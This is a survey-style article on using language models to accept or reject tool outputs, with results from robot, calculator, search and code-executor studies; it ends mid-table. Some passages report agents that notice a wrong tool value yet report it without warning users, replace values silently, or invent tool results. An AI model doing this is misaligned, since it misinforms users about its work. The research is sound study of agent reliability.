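# Language models as verifiers of tool outputs: accept-or-reject judgements and their reliability

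## What the verifier is asked to decide

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling other programs, known as tools, and reading what they return. Tools include calculators, databases, object detectors and planners that propose a robot's next movement. Any of them can return a wrong result without an error message. One safeguard is to show the result to a language model and ask it to answer "accept" or "reject". This model is called the verifier, and it may be the same model that runs the agent.

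*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated household robot whose object detector labels a tomato "apple". The detector reports no fault, so the action planner uses the label and plans for a kitchen with an apple in it. If the task needs the tomato, the robot will probably fail, with no error message to show where the mistake occurred. A person glancing at the camera image would see the mistake at once. The hope is that a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text as input, can do the same.

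### The loop

An agent keeps a running history of the task, its actions and their results. In the common ReAct design, the model reads this history, picks a tool and its arguments, and receives a result, which goes onto the end of the history. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, a system for analysing satellite and aerial images, write the step as

h_t = h_{t−1} ⊕ (a_t, R_t)

where h is the history, a_t the action, R_t the result, and ⊕ means "append". Nothing in this rule depends on whether R_t is right. The label "apple" enters the history on the same terms as a correct label would, and every later step can build on it.

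After the agent calls a tool, the verifier receives the task, the image and the tool's output, and decides whether to accept the output. If it accepts, the output is added to the history. If it rejects, the history in Liu and colleagues' system receives the action, the verdict and the verifier's reason, but not the output, and the agent has to change the tool's arguments or try another tool. Their verifier can also request more evidence before deciding. It is the same model as the agent but runs in a separate context, so it does not receive the agent's earlier reasoning.

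Sun and colleagues' prompt for checking the object detector gives the verifier the camera image, the detector's output, the kinds of object the detector knows, the robot's task, and the steps already finished and still to come. In one example, the robot has picked up an apple and must cook it in a microwave and then put it in the sink. The detector reports only a countertop, having discarded an apple, a knife and a dining table as too uncertain. Accepting this output means judging that it describes the scene well enough for the task, which depends largely on whether a microwave is in view. For the planner, the verifier has to predict whether the proposed action would succeed.

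A verdict also needs something to act on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on counting questions, using a database service that returned wrong counts. Without a guard, 74.0% of the answers were wrong. With a judge model that had the results of extra consistency queries, 71.2% were still wrong when the agent received the verdict as advice, but only 6.1% were wrong when the surrounding code blocked the values the judge had flagged. When the judge's verdict could block values but the judge lacked the extra query results, 70.8% of answers were wrong.

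### Silent errors and where they come from

A silent error is a wrong tool output that comes with no error message. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from e-commerce workflows, also requires the output to differ from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet look plausible and fit the expected format. In its example, a profiling tool should describe a football fan's interest as "local sports", but after an update it returns "blockchain" because one of the videos the fan watched mentioned blockchain-based fan tokens. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, uses a broader definition that includes merely incomplete or ambiguous results, provided the call looked successful and nothing disclosed the limitation. On that definition, a list of true records counts as a failure if the service cut it short without notice.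 Dip and colleagues found that 6 of the 14 public research services they could test for this did so when asked for too many records per page.

Sun and colleagues trace tool errors to three sources.

- The tool's input. Malformed input usually triggers an error message, but well-formed input with the wrong content often does not. Dip and colleagues describe a catalogue service that receives a misnamed filter, ignores it, counts every sample that meets the remaining condition, and returns the number with a status code that signals success.
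- Missing context. A robot cannot see into a closed cupboard, so a plan made early in a task may overlook the object inside. The plan can be sensible given what the planner knew and still be wrong.
- The tool itself. Here the input and the context are fine and the tool still gets it wrong, as with the tomato. Learned tools such as detectors are especially prone to this. A low confidence score sometimes gives the error away, but a tool can also be confidently wrong.

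These categories can overlap. In the catalogue case, the service's documentation gave the wrong filter name, the agent passed it on, and the service accepted a name it did not recognise. That failure could belong under any of the three headings. The verifier should reject a wrong count whatever caused it, but the repair depends on the cause. The agent needs to correct the call if the input was bad, or use a different tool if the tool was bad. Sun and colleagues therefore treat detecting a failure, finding its cause and planning the recovery as separate problems, of which an accept-or-reject verdict addresses only the first.

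Some silent errors cannot be detected from what the verifier sees. The wrong counts in Dip and colleagues' experiments were well formed and internally consistent, so only further queries could expose them. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because the agent likewise has no evidence that a value is stale. Errors from visual tools seem easier to detect, because the camera image exists independently of the detector's output and the verifier can compare the two, provided it can read the image well enough.

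### Which errors matter

A tool output can be wrong and still good enough. If the robot needs the tomato, calling it an apple ruins the task, while a mislabelled loaf of bread on the same counter may do no harm. Sun and colleagues express this with a threshold:

d(o, o*) > ε ⟹ s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o*)

Here o is the tool's output, o* is the correct output, and d is the distance between them. ŷ is the final result of the task, and s is a score for how well the task went. If d exceeds the threshold ε, the task goes worse than it would have with the correct output. Such an error is task-critical, and the verifier should reject the output. If d is below ε, the verifier should accept the output despite the error.

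The formula does not specify how to measure d. A plain count of wrong labels would treat an error on the tomato the same as an error on the bread, so d has to give more weight to the objects the task needs. The same detector output can therefore deserve acceptance in one task and rejection in another, and a verifier that sees the image and the labels but not the task cannot apply the threshold. No verifier has o* to compare with, so it has to estimate from the image how far off the output is and then judge whether the difference matters. A model might be good at one of these and poor at the other.

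Sun and colleagues give each source of error a tolerance of its own:

d(i, i*) < ε_i and d(c, c*) < ε_c and d(t, t*) < ε_t ⟹ d(o, o*) < ε

where i is the input, c the context, t the tool, and the starred versions are the ideal ones. If all three are close enough to ideal, the output is acceptable. Their text makes a stronger claim, that the output is accurate if and only if all three conditions hold, but the formula runs in one direction only, and that seems the safer reading. A text-recognition program can read a blurred photograph correctly. A verifier that rejected every output with a doubtful input would throw away good results. In the other direction, a verifier that works widens all three tolerances, because the system can then live with poorer tools.

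### Three judgements under one name

Researchers use "verification" for at least three different judgements. One is whether another tool's output, such as that of the robot's detector, is good enough for the task.

A model can also be asked to judge its own answer. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models answer questions about medical images. They froze each answer, then gave the same model the image, question and answer in a fresh context and asked whether the answer was correct. A reference answer, hidden from the model, determined whether it was.

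Finally, a verifier can be asked to judge an agent's whole run after it ends. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave verifiers the full record of a run, a sequence of screenshots and actions, and asked whether the agent had done what the user wanted. One task was to put the least expensive opaque phone case in a shopping cart.

The term "self-verification" does not distinguish between the first two of these judgements, since it can mean that the verifier is the same model as the agent or that it wrote the answer. In Liu and colleagues' system, the verifier is the same model as the agent, but the outputs it checks come from separate tools. If one of those tools called that same model, the model would in effect be checking its own answer.

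Results for one kind of judgement may not apply to another, and the best-documented reason is authorship, meaning whether the verifier wrote the answer it is judging. All six models that Jin and colleagues tested were more willing to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for each verifier's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. On average, 14 models without special training for reasoning reached the correct answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own turn.

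Models may judge tool outputs more reliably than self-checking figures suggest, because a detector's mistakes come from outside the model. But verifiers can still be lenient with errors they didn't make. Andrade and colleagues found that verifiers tended to approve flawed runs even when the agent came from a different model family, a tendency they call agreement bias. In Tsui's follow-up, models were shown errors they had earlier made and left uncorrected, presented as if from outside, and caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

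The standard of correctness also differs. A detector's output can be acceptable despite tolerable errors, whereas a medical answer has to match its reference. For finished tasks, the standard is often a script that checks a few features of the final state, and such scripts can be lenient. Andrade and colleagues describe an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of some kind but bought the first search result without comparing prices. The script passed the run, so a verifier that rejected it for the missing price comparison would be marked wrong.

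### Counting right and wrong verdicts

In an invented example, a verifier judges 100 tool outputs. Of these, 80 are correct or wrong only in tolerable ways, and 20 contain a task-critical error.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 72 | 8 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Wrong output | 12 (false acceptances) | 8 | 20 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Plain accuracy is 80%, even though the verifier accepts more than half of the wrong outputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct outputs accepted (90%) and the share of wrong outputs rejected (40%), which is 65%, compared with 50% for chance.

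Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Sun and colleagues use it for a correct output that the model rejects. Jin and colleagues and Andrade and colleagues use it for a wrong candidate that the model accepts, so their false positive rate is the false acceptance rate.

Many papers report F1 instead, as Sun and colleagues do for their robot experiment. F1 requires choosing one of the two classes as "positive". It is twice the number of positive cases that the verifier labelled positive, divided by the number it labelled positive plus the number that really are positive. For the 100 verdicts in the table, F1 is 2 × 72 / (84 + 80) = 0.88 if "correct output" is the positive class, but 2 × 8 / (16 + 20) = 0.44 if "wrong output" is. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which class was positive.

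F1 also rewards a verifier that does not look at anything. Let π be the positive class's share of n cases, and let the verifier answer "positive" every time. It labels n cases positive, πn cases really are positive, and it gets all of those right, so

F1 = 2πn / (n + πn) = 2π / (1 + π)

On balanced data, where π = 0.5, always accepting scores 0.67, while a coin flip scores about 0.5. At π = 0.8, the share of correct outputs in the table, always accepting scores 0.89 and narrowly beats the verifier above, even though it catches no errors and the verifier caught 8. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information about the cases maximises its expected F1 by calling everything positive.

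Balanced accuracy avoids this defect. A verifier that always gives the same answer gets one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, so it scores 50% whatever the mix of cases. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend the measure for choosing between language models that act as judges. In one of their examples, 8.3% of the cases are violations. One judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other cases, while a second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy and F1, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75.

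Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a verifier errs mainly by accepting wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones. A verifier that accepted 10% of wrong outputs and rejected 60% of correct ones would also score 65%, but it would stall the agent instead of misleading it. Readers need both error rates to tell these verifiers apart. Overall accuracy can conceal the same difference. Andrade and colleagues report verifiers with an overall accuracy of about 70% that recognised about 97% of successful runs but passed roughly half of the failed ones.

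## What agents do with wrong tool outputs when no check is requested

A verifier requires an extra model call for every output it checks, so it is worth having only if it stops errors that the agent would otherwise pass on. Even when it is not told to check, an agent may ignore a wrong result, recompute it or look for the information elsewhere. Most experiments that measure how often this happens use tools that return text or numbers.

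### How often wrong outputs reach the answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and falsified what the tools returned.

- Web search, for 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results to support a fixed wrong answer. The plausible errors were values that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right one, such as Olaf Scholz for the current German chancellor. Other versions used the answer to an unrelated question ("11") or an invented name or absurd number.
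- A sub-agent, meaning a second language model that summarises documents for the first. The researchers replaced one headline claim in each summary with a false one. In another version they added a false claim and left the true ones in place.
- A code executor, for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided the program's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed its sign in half of the problems. Another version used factors of up to 101.

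The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer used the false content, out of those in which a tool returned it. An agent that searches for something it doesn't know has little choice but to believe the result, so the researchers also report an override rate. This is the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Averaged over the 14 models, the results were:

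| | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adoption, plausible errors | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Override, plausible errors | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Adoption, other errors | 12.6% (unrelated answer), 36.9% (invented answer) | 27.3% (added claim) | 24.5% (larger factor) |

Adoption rates varied widely across models and types of error. With the code executor, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the plausible errors and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%, although GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the problems unaided. Agents adopted conspicuous errors less often. They accepted 14.7% of wrong numbers with the sign reversed, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign. They also adopted 13.0% of errors in addition, compared with 57.1% of errors in logarithms.

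Deferring to a search engine is sensible when a fact may have changed since the model's training, but the override rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving the falsified results.

A smaller search test put 90 questions to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the plausible errors and had override rates of 33.3% to 40.0%. Each question was run only once, so these rates are very uncertain (Claude Sonnet 5's override rate could be anywhere from 14% to 55%), but none of the models came close to ignoring the false results. Newer versions of these models have since appeared.

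Adoption was highest, at 94.7%, when a sub-agent read a long document that the agent could not see and reported on it. The override rate there was 91.9%, but this is weak evidence because some of the "known" answers were probably guesses. The questions had four options, and the models got only 40.3% right without the report.

Whether an agent adopts a wrong result can depend on how the result arrives. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in the prompt. Search and sub-agent results showed no such gap. The cause is uncertain because the two conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool at all. Still, the gap gives some reason to hope that a model will judge a number more critically when the number is presented as a claim to check.

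For an agent without a verifier, the adoption rate corresponds to a verifier's false acceptance rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of wrong outputs, as in the previous section's invented example, and checks outputs for an agent that would adopt 35.5% of them. If the two fail independently, about 21% of wrong outputs still reach the answer (0.6 × 0.355). If both tend to accept the same errors, the figure can be as high as 35.5%, the same as with no verifier.

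### The damage compared with a clean run

Adoption rates don't show how often the agent would have failed anyway. To account for this, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, ran each task twice with the same model, once normally and once with a wrong value in the first tool call. This introduces the error one step earlier than in Yang and colleagues' tests. For example, the model asks for the weather in London, the surrounding code sends "Manchester" to the tool, and the tool returns a correct result for the wrong city. The agent can notice the mistake only from that result.

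Over 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose by 22.0 percentage points, from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. Many of the runs never completed a tool call, so the wrong value could not affect the answer. In the 376 pairs where the altered call ran without errors, the share rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. These pairs were selected by what happened in the altered run, so the larger figure describes those runs and is not a clean causal estimate. Altogether, 286 answers went from right to wrong, and in 157 of these cases the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

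Gemini-2.0-Flash was almost unaffected, but only because it called no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, often inventing results instead. An agent that doesn't call its tools will look robust in any test of this kind.

The size of the effect may not carry over to current agents, because the models tested are old (they include GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini) and the prompt did not list the parameters the tools expected, which caused many failed calls. The size also depends heavily on the scoring method. Gurram used a program that compares each answer with what the tools should have returned. On the same pairs, a majority vote of three language-model judges, which were given only a description of the task, showed a rise of 2.5 points. Earlier versions of the paper relied on such judges, and the current version replaces their figures with the program's.

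### Doubts that stay out of the answer

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning behind adopted errors in six models and found that agents often notice a problem with a wrong result before adopting it. Full reasoning is available for two Qwen models. The smaller mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of the 355 code-executor runs in which it went on to report the wrong number, and the larger in 96.0% of 173 such runs. The reasoning contained the correct number in 73.0% and 64.2% of these runs, respectively. The smaller model never warned the user, and the larger did so in 12 runs. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning, or 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users unusually often.

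The "conflict" label is broad and includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The correct number is harder to dismiss. Mentions of conflict were much less common for two GPT models, at 4.1% and 13.8% of code-executor runs, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

So part of the failure happens after the model has detected the error. The model works out the right number but reports the tool's, perhaps because the prompt told it to use the tool. A separate accept-or-reject question could draw out the model's doubts and prevent some of these errors, provided the surrounding code acts on the verdict. It would help less with search, where the same two models mentioned a conflict in only 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs in which they adopted the error.

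Agents also sometimes discard a wrong result without leaving any sign that they checked it. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school-level word problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value on 15% of calls, usually off by 1 or 2. These models received no warning, whereas Sun and colleagues had earlier asked models to spot a broken calculator's mistakes. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy.

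A program that looks for repeated tool calls would record no verification in that run. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated a calculation in only 62 of 1,000 runs, but it did not trust the tool blindly. Of the 460 wrong results that the researchers could trace, it used 43 and replaced 260 without saying so. Across the eight models, these silent replacements made up 10% to 85% of the traceable errors. The shares are approximate because the researchers classified a replacement as silent when certain phrases were absent, and some models do not return all their reasoning.

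A repeated tool call is also poor evidence that an agent checked the output. When one of the researchers reviewed the automatic "verified" labels, agreement beyond chance was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most of the disputed labels had been given to agents that merely repeated a call, often because they were stuck in a loop. Two other reviewers, who could not see the labels, agreed with each other no better. It is therefore safer to measure what an agent did with a wrong value than whether it appeared to check.

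Silent correction depends on whether the model can redo the work. Adeniji and colleagues also set chemistry questions that required looking up molecular energies, which a model cannot recompute. Five models used the wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 traceable cases (97%) and repeated the faulty lookup in 2 of 718. They also used more of the calculator's wrong results in chemistry (63%) than in the word problems (11%), and never repeated a faulty calculation. The chemistry errors were also harder to spot, because they were 5% shifts in long decimals, so the comparison shows the direction of the change better than its size.

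### Instructions, labels and training

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt. Yang and colleagues tried three such instructions on six models. Each cell below gives the adoption rate for plausible errors, followed by accuracy when the tool's results were correct.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
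| Compare results with your own knowledge | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Report conflicts to the user | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Comparing results with prior knowledge reduced adoption of wrong results most for search and the sub-agent, but accuracy with correct results fell by 3.3 and 4.4 points, which suggests that the agents also began to distrust good outputs. The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy with correct results. Its benefit was modest, but the test design limited it because further calls were falsified in the same way and could not supply the right answer.

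Labels on the search results had less effect. Without labels, the six models adopted 75.4% of the errors. Labelling each result "Low" reliability, with an instruction in the prompt to consider the label, only reduced this to 70.3%, compared with 74.9% for the label "High". Naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit reduced it to between 71.1% and 72.4%, depending on the source.

Further training did not solve the problem either. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two responses, lowered adoption of wrong tool results in all three models tested. The largest drop was only 4.7 percentage points, and the model with that drop lost 1.7 points of accuracy when the tool results were correct. Training on examples of successful resistance raised adoption in two of the three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, where it rose from 68.8% to 78.6%. Reinforcement learning that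 rewarded correct answers lowered adoption in one model and raised it in two.

The researchers also examined three models' internal activations after a code executor had returned a result. A simple classifier using these activations distinguished correct from falsified results almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then used activation steering, adding a vector pointing from "correct" towards "falsified" to the activations while the model wrote its answer. This generally reduced adoption. For Qwen3-30B, mild steering also improved accuracy on falsified results without reducing it on correct ones. The other two models gained little accuracy, and the strongest steering made all three less accurate even when the tool was right.

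### When the check returns more bad evidence

An agent that checks a tool's output often has only the same tool, or the same data source, to check with. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this situation with ToxicBench, a set of questions about small data tables. A program between the agent and its tools alters what a tool returns, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The program leaves the table intact, so an agent that goes back to the rows can find the right answer.

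On 118 tasks, a GPT model running in three agent frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time when its tool results were left unaltered. When a program falsified the first suitable result, success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. This drop understates the harm to agents that received a false result, because in 14% to 26% of runs the agent never made a call whose result the program could falsify.

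The researchers then compared ways of checking, using Claude Haiku 4.5. A single run succeeded on 89% of the falsified tasks. Starting afresh and keeping the second answer raised this to 100%. Giving the first answer to a second run with instructions to verify it gave only 90%, or 97% with a checklist of items such as units, filters and labels. The plain retry reached 100% because only the first tool result was false, so the second run received genuine ones. When people re-scored 20 of the tasks, the verification runs rose from 80% to 100%, level with the retries. The automatic scorer had marked some good answers wrong, so the figures don't show that asking for verification is worse than retrying.

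A smaller experiment with 24 tasks isolated the effect of the evidence. When the second-stage results were accurate, retries succeeded in 48 of 48 attempts and reviews of the first answer in 47 of 48. When the results were false, neither ever succeeded.

In the last test, later results could also be false, each with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these 101 runs, every relevant check returned falsified evidence. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but the scorer could find the correct answer in the evidence of only one run. So most of these agents adopted the false answer without receiving a correction. Repeating a query can reveal an error only if the second result can differ from the first when the first is wrong.

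### Wrong outputs from visual tools

Unlike most of the agents above, a VLM can check a tool's output against the image. Few studies test whether it does. Some falsify detections or image crops, but none seem to falsify depth maps or text read from images.

The closest experiment is in *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026). *ToolGate* gave a vision-language model photographs known to contain an object, along with a written detector report. When the report correctly said that the detector had found the object, the model put the probability that the object was visible at 0.993. When the report falsely said that the detector had found nothing, the probability fell to 0.142. A prompt telling the model to distrust tools that contradict the image raised it only to 0.461.

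The same researchers estimated the harm from naturally occurring errors in visual tools. Their agent had six tools, including object detection, text recognition and depth estimation. In 309 calls, the agent had the right answer before the tool returned a wrong output. In 43 of these (13.9%), its answer afterwards was wrong. The figure is rough because a VLM decided which outputs were wrong, and two runs of it disagreed on 35% of the cases. The rate is far lower than the adoption rates for search, but some of the tool errors may have been irrelevant to the question.

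Results with image crops are more mixed. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six models that zoom in on parts of an image, replacing each requested crop with one from a random other location. On one benchmark, two models' scores barely changed (DeepEyes went from 83.3% to 83.8%), apparently because they made little use of the crops. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 91.1% to 30.4%. Its reasoning often included a statement that the crop did not match the request, but it then made more crop calls, and 59.2% of its runs hit the limit on tool calls. The model rejected the wrong crops but still failed because it had no way to recover.

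However, VLMs don't always defer to a tool. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed an essential part from objects in 452 photographs, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly said "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the pictures. The researchers then gave each model a detector report correctly stating that the part was absent, and asked it to reconsider. Between 44% and 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

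A report of "not detected" thus overrode what one model could plainly see, but often failed to correct nine others that relied on expectation. The experiments used different models, prompts and questions, so we cannot tell from them when a VLM will accept its tool's output. Luo and colleagues also gave the report only where it was true, so we do not know whether the models that rejected it would also have rejected a false one.

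## A direct test on a household robot's detector and planner

Sun and colleagues showed a VLM the view from a household robot's camera, along with the output of the robot's object detector or action planner, and told it to accept or reject that output. The earlier visual-tool experiments gave a model a false report and recorded its subsequent answer, but didn't ask it to judge the report itself. This seems to be the first test of its kind on a robot's own tools. It was presented in November 2024, so the results are for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and some older text models, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones.

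They began with a calculator, where the researchers know the right answer to every question and the verifier needs no image.

### A calculator that returns wrong numbers

A program generated 300 equations, each with three random integers and two operators, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The integers lay between −20 and 20 in the easy equations and between −1,000 and 1,000 in the hardest. Each prompt contained an equation and a calculator result that the researchers had corrupted in one of three ways. They replaced a digit (25 became 21), inserted or removed digits to change the number's size (25 became 205), or reversed the sign (25 became −25). The model had to give the answer and could refer to the calculator.

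| Model | No calculator, best prompt | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than with none. GPT-3.5 lost 62.6 points, although the paper's text gives the largest loss as 47 points, which is Command-R's figure. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 held up well when the calculator reversed the sign, and no model held up well against the other types of corruption.

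Part of the loss comes from the choice of prompts. Each model's score without a calculator is its best, from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and, for four of the five models, included worked examples. The calculator scores come from a simpler prompt. When the calculator prompt also asked for reasoning and included worked examples, GPT-3.5 reached 87%, GPT-4 90% and Gemini 1.5 94% with the broken calculator and no warning, about as good as their scores without a calculator. Command-R+ reached 71% and Command-R only 11%. Sun and colleagues do not describe these worked examples, which would have served as a warning if any of them showed a wrong result and how to overrule it.

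The explicit warning was a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify its output. As the table shows, it helped GPT-3.5 and Command-R+ a great deal but had no effect on Command-R. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81%.

### Accepting or rejecting the number

Rejecting a wrong number should be easier than replacing it, so the researchers next asked the same models only to accept or reject each result. They added 300 correct results to the 300 corrupted ones, so plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy and chance is 50%. They tried two more aids, a confidence score and a checklist. Each cell below gives accuracy without step-by-step reasoning, then with it.

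| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% / 70% | 86% / 67% | 86% / 83% | 83% / 75% |
| GPT-4 | 92% / 96% | 95% / 97% | 94% / 96% | 91% / 94% |
| Command-R | 62% / 59% | 64% / 68% | 67% / 80% | 60% / 71% |
| Command-R+ | 83% / 73% | 89% / 78% | 87% / 81% | 77% / 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 92% / 95% | 94% / 96% | 94% / 96% | 96% / 89% |

GPT-4 reached 97% at best, while Command-R stayed near 60% without help. GPT-3.5's results are the clearest sign that detecting an error is easier than correcting it. It had answered only 23% of the equations correctly when the calculator was wrong and it was given no warning, but 79% of its verdicts were right.

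The results with the confidence score are too favourable. A calculator does not output a confidence score, so the researchers computed one from the number of character changes between the corrupted and correct results. No real tool could supply this score, because it depends on the right answer. Command-R's best result, 80%, used it. The checklist gave a similar but smaller advantage, because it covered the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and the remaining digits, which are the features the researchers had corrupted.

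The aids also changed the type of error. Without a warning, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, erred mostly by accepting wrong results. With one, they tended strongly to reject results, including many correct ones. The larger models made the two errors at similar rates. Sun and colleagues describe this shift without giving the error rates, so the table does not show how many more correct results a model rejected as it caught more wrong ones.

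Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy with every prompt and Command-R+'s with three of the four. Most of the errors made with reasoning were false rejections, which the researchers traced to the model miscopying the equation into its working. Suppose the calculator correctly returns 243 for 9 × (20 + 7), but the model copies the equation as 9 × (20 + 1). It gets 189 and rejects the correct result because the numbers differ. When the calculator is wrong, the same mistake doesn't change the verdict, because the numbers still differ. The errors from faulty working are therefore almost all false rejections. The researchers suggest splitting the check into two calls, one to solve the equation and one to compare the answers. They did not test this, and a miscopied equation in the first call would still lead to a false rejection in the second.

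### Which wrong numbers the models caught

Models rejected wrong results more often when more characters had been changed, and the rejection rate was much less closely related to the size of the numerical error. Changing 123 to 119 shifts the value by 4 and changes two characters, while changing it to −123 shifts the value by 246 and adds only one. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were comparing strings more than doing arithmetic.

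The models also differed in which type of corruption they caught most often. It was a reversed sign for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, a change of magnitude for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+. Most of them caught a wrong last digit more often than a wrong digit elsewhere, as a person doing mental arithmetic might. Every model's rejection rate dropped sharply when the correct answer exceeded a million.

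It is unclear whether a verifier must be able to solve a problem to spot a wrong solution. Models caught more errors in equations that they could solve unaided, but GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ also rejected most of the wrong results for equations that they had failed with every prompt. The researchers see this as a promising sign for using language models to supervise tools, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each failed about 30 equations at most, and the analysis covers only corrupted results. A model that is unsure of a hard equation may reject any answer to it, right or wrong, and would still score well.

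### The robot's tools and the four prompts

Sun and colleagues used ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and FILM, an existing agent made of separate modules. FILM's detector is a neural network that finds and outlines objects. Its planner is a path-finding algorithm that chooses the next action from the robot's internal map. The researchers collected 490 proposed actions and 214 detector outputs from the robot's runs without corrupting any of them, so the mistakes were the modules' own.

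The correct verdict on each action depended on whether the simulator had recorded it as a success, so an action that would succeed without bringing the task any closer counts as acceptable. For the detector, the researchers had the simulator's record of what was in view. The correct verdict was "reject" if the detector had made a mistake about an object important to the task, and "accept" otherwise.

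The planner prompt contains the camera image, a description of how the planner works, and the actions it can propose. It also gives the task, the finished subgoals and the current one, the objects seen in the room, and the outcomes of the robot's latest actions. In one example, the robot has to pick up a pillow and turn on a lamp. After 56 steps the planner proposes picking up the pillow, and the verifier has to judge whether the robot can see it well enough and reach it. In addition to the contents described in the first section, the detector prompt states that mistakes about objects the task does not need are acceptable.

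Each prompt came in four versions:

- No warning. Nothing in the prompt suggests that the tool might be wrong.
- Disclaimer. The prompt adds that the tool can be wrong and asks the verifier to check the output against the image and the robot's state.
- Confidence score. The prompt adds a number to the disclaimer. For the detector, it is the raw score for each object, with a note that the robot ignores anything below 60 out of 100. One example lists a countertop at 63.31, a dining table at 47.09 and an apple at 3.09. The planner produces no such score, so the researchers used the share of the robot's last five actions that had succeeded.
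- Checklist. The prompt lists common failures. An action may fail because the object is too far away or hard to see, because something blocks the path, or because the place to put an object is already occupied. A detector may miss small objects such as keys, or confuse similar ones such as an apple and a tomato.

Each cell gives the F1 score without step-by-step reasoning, then with it.

| Tool and verifier | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
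|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, GPT-4o | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.44 / 0.60 |
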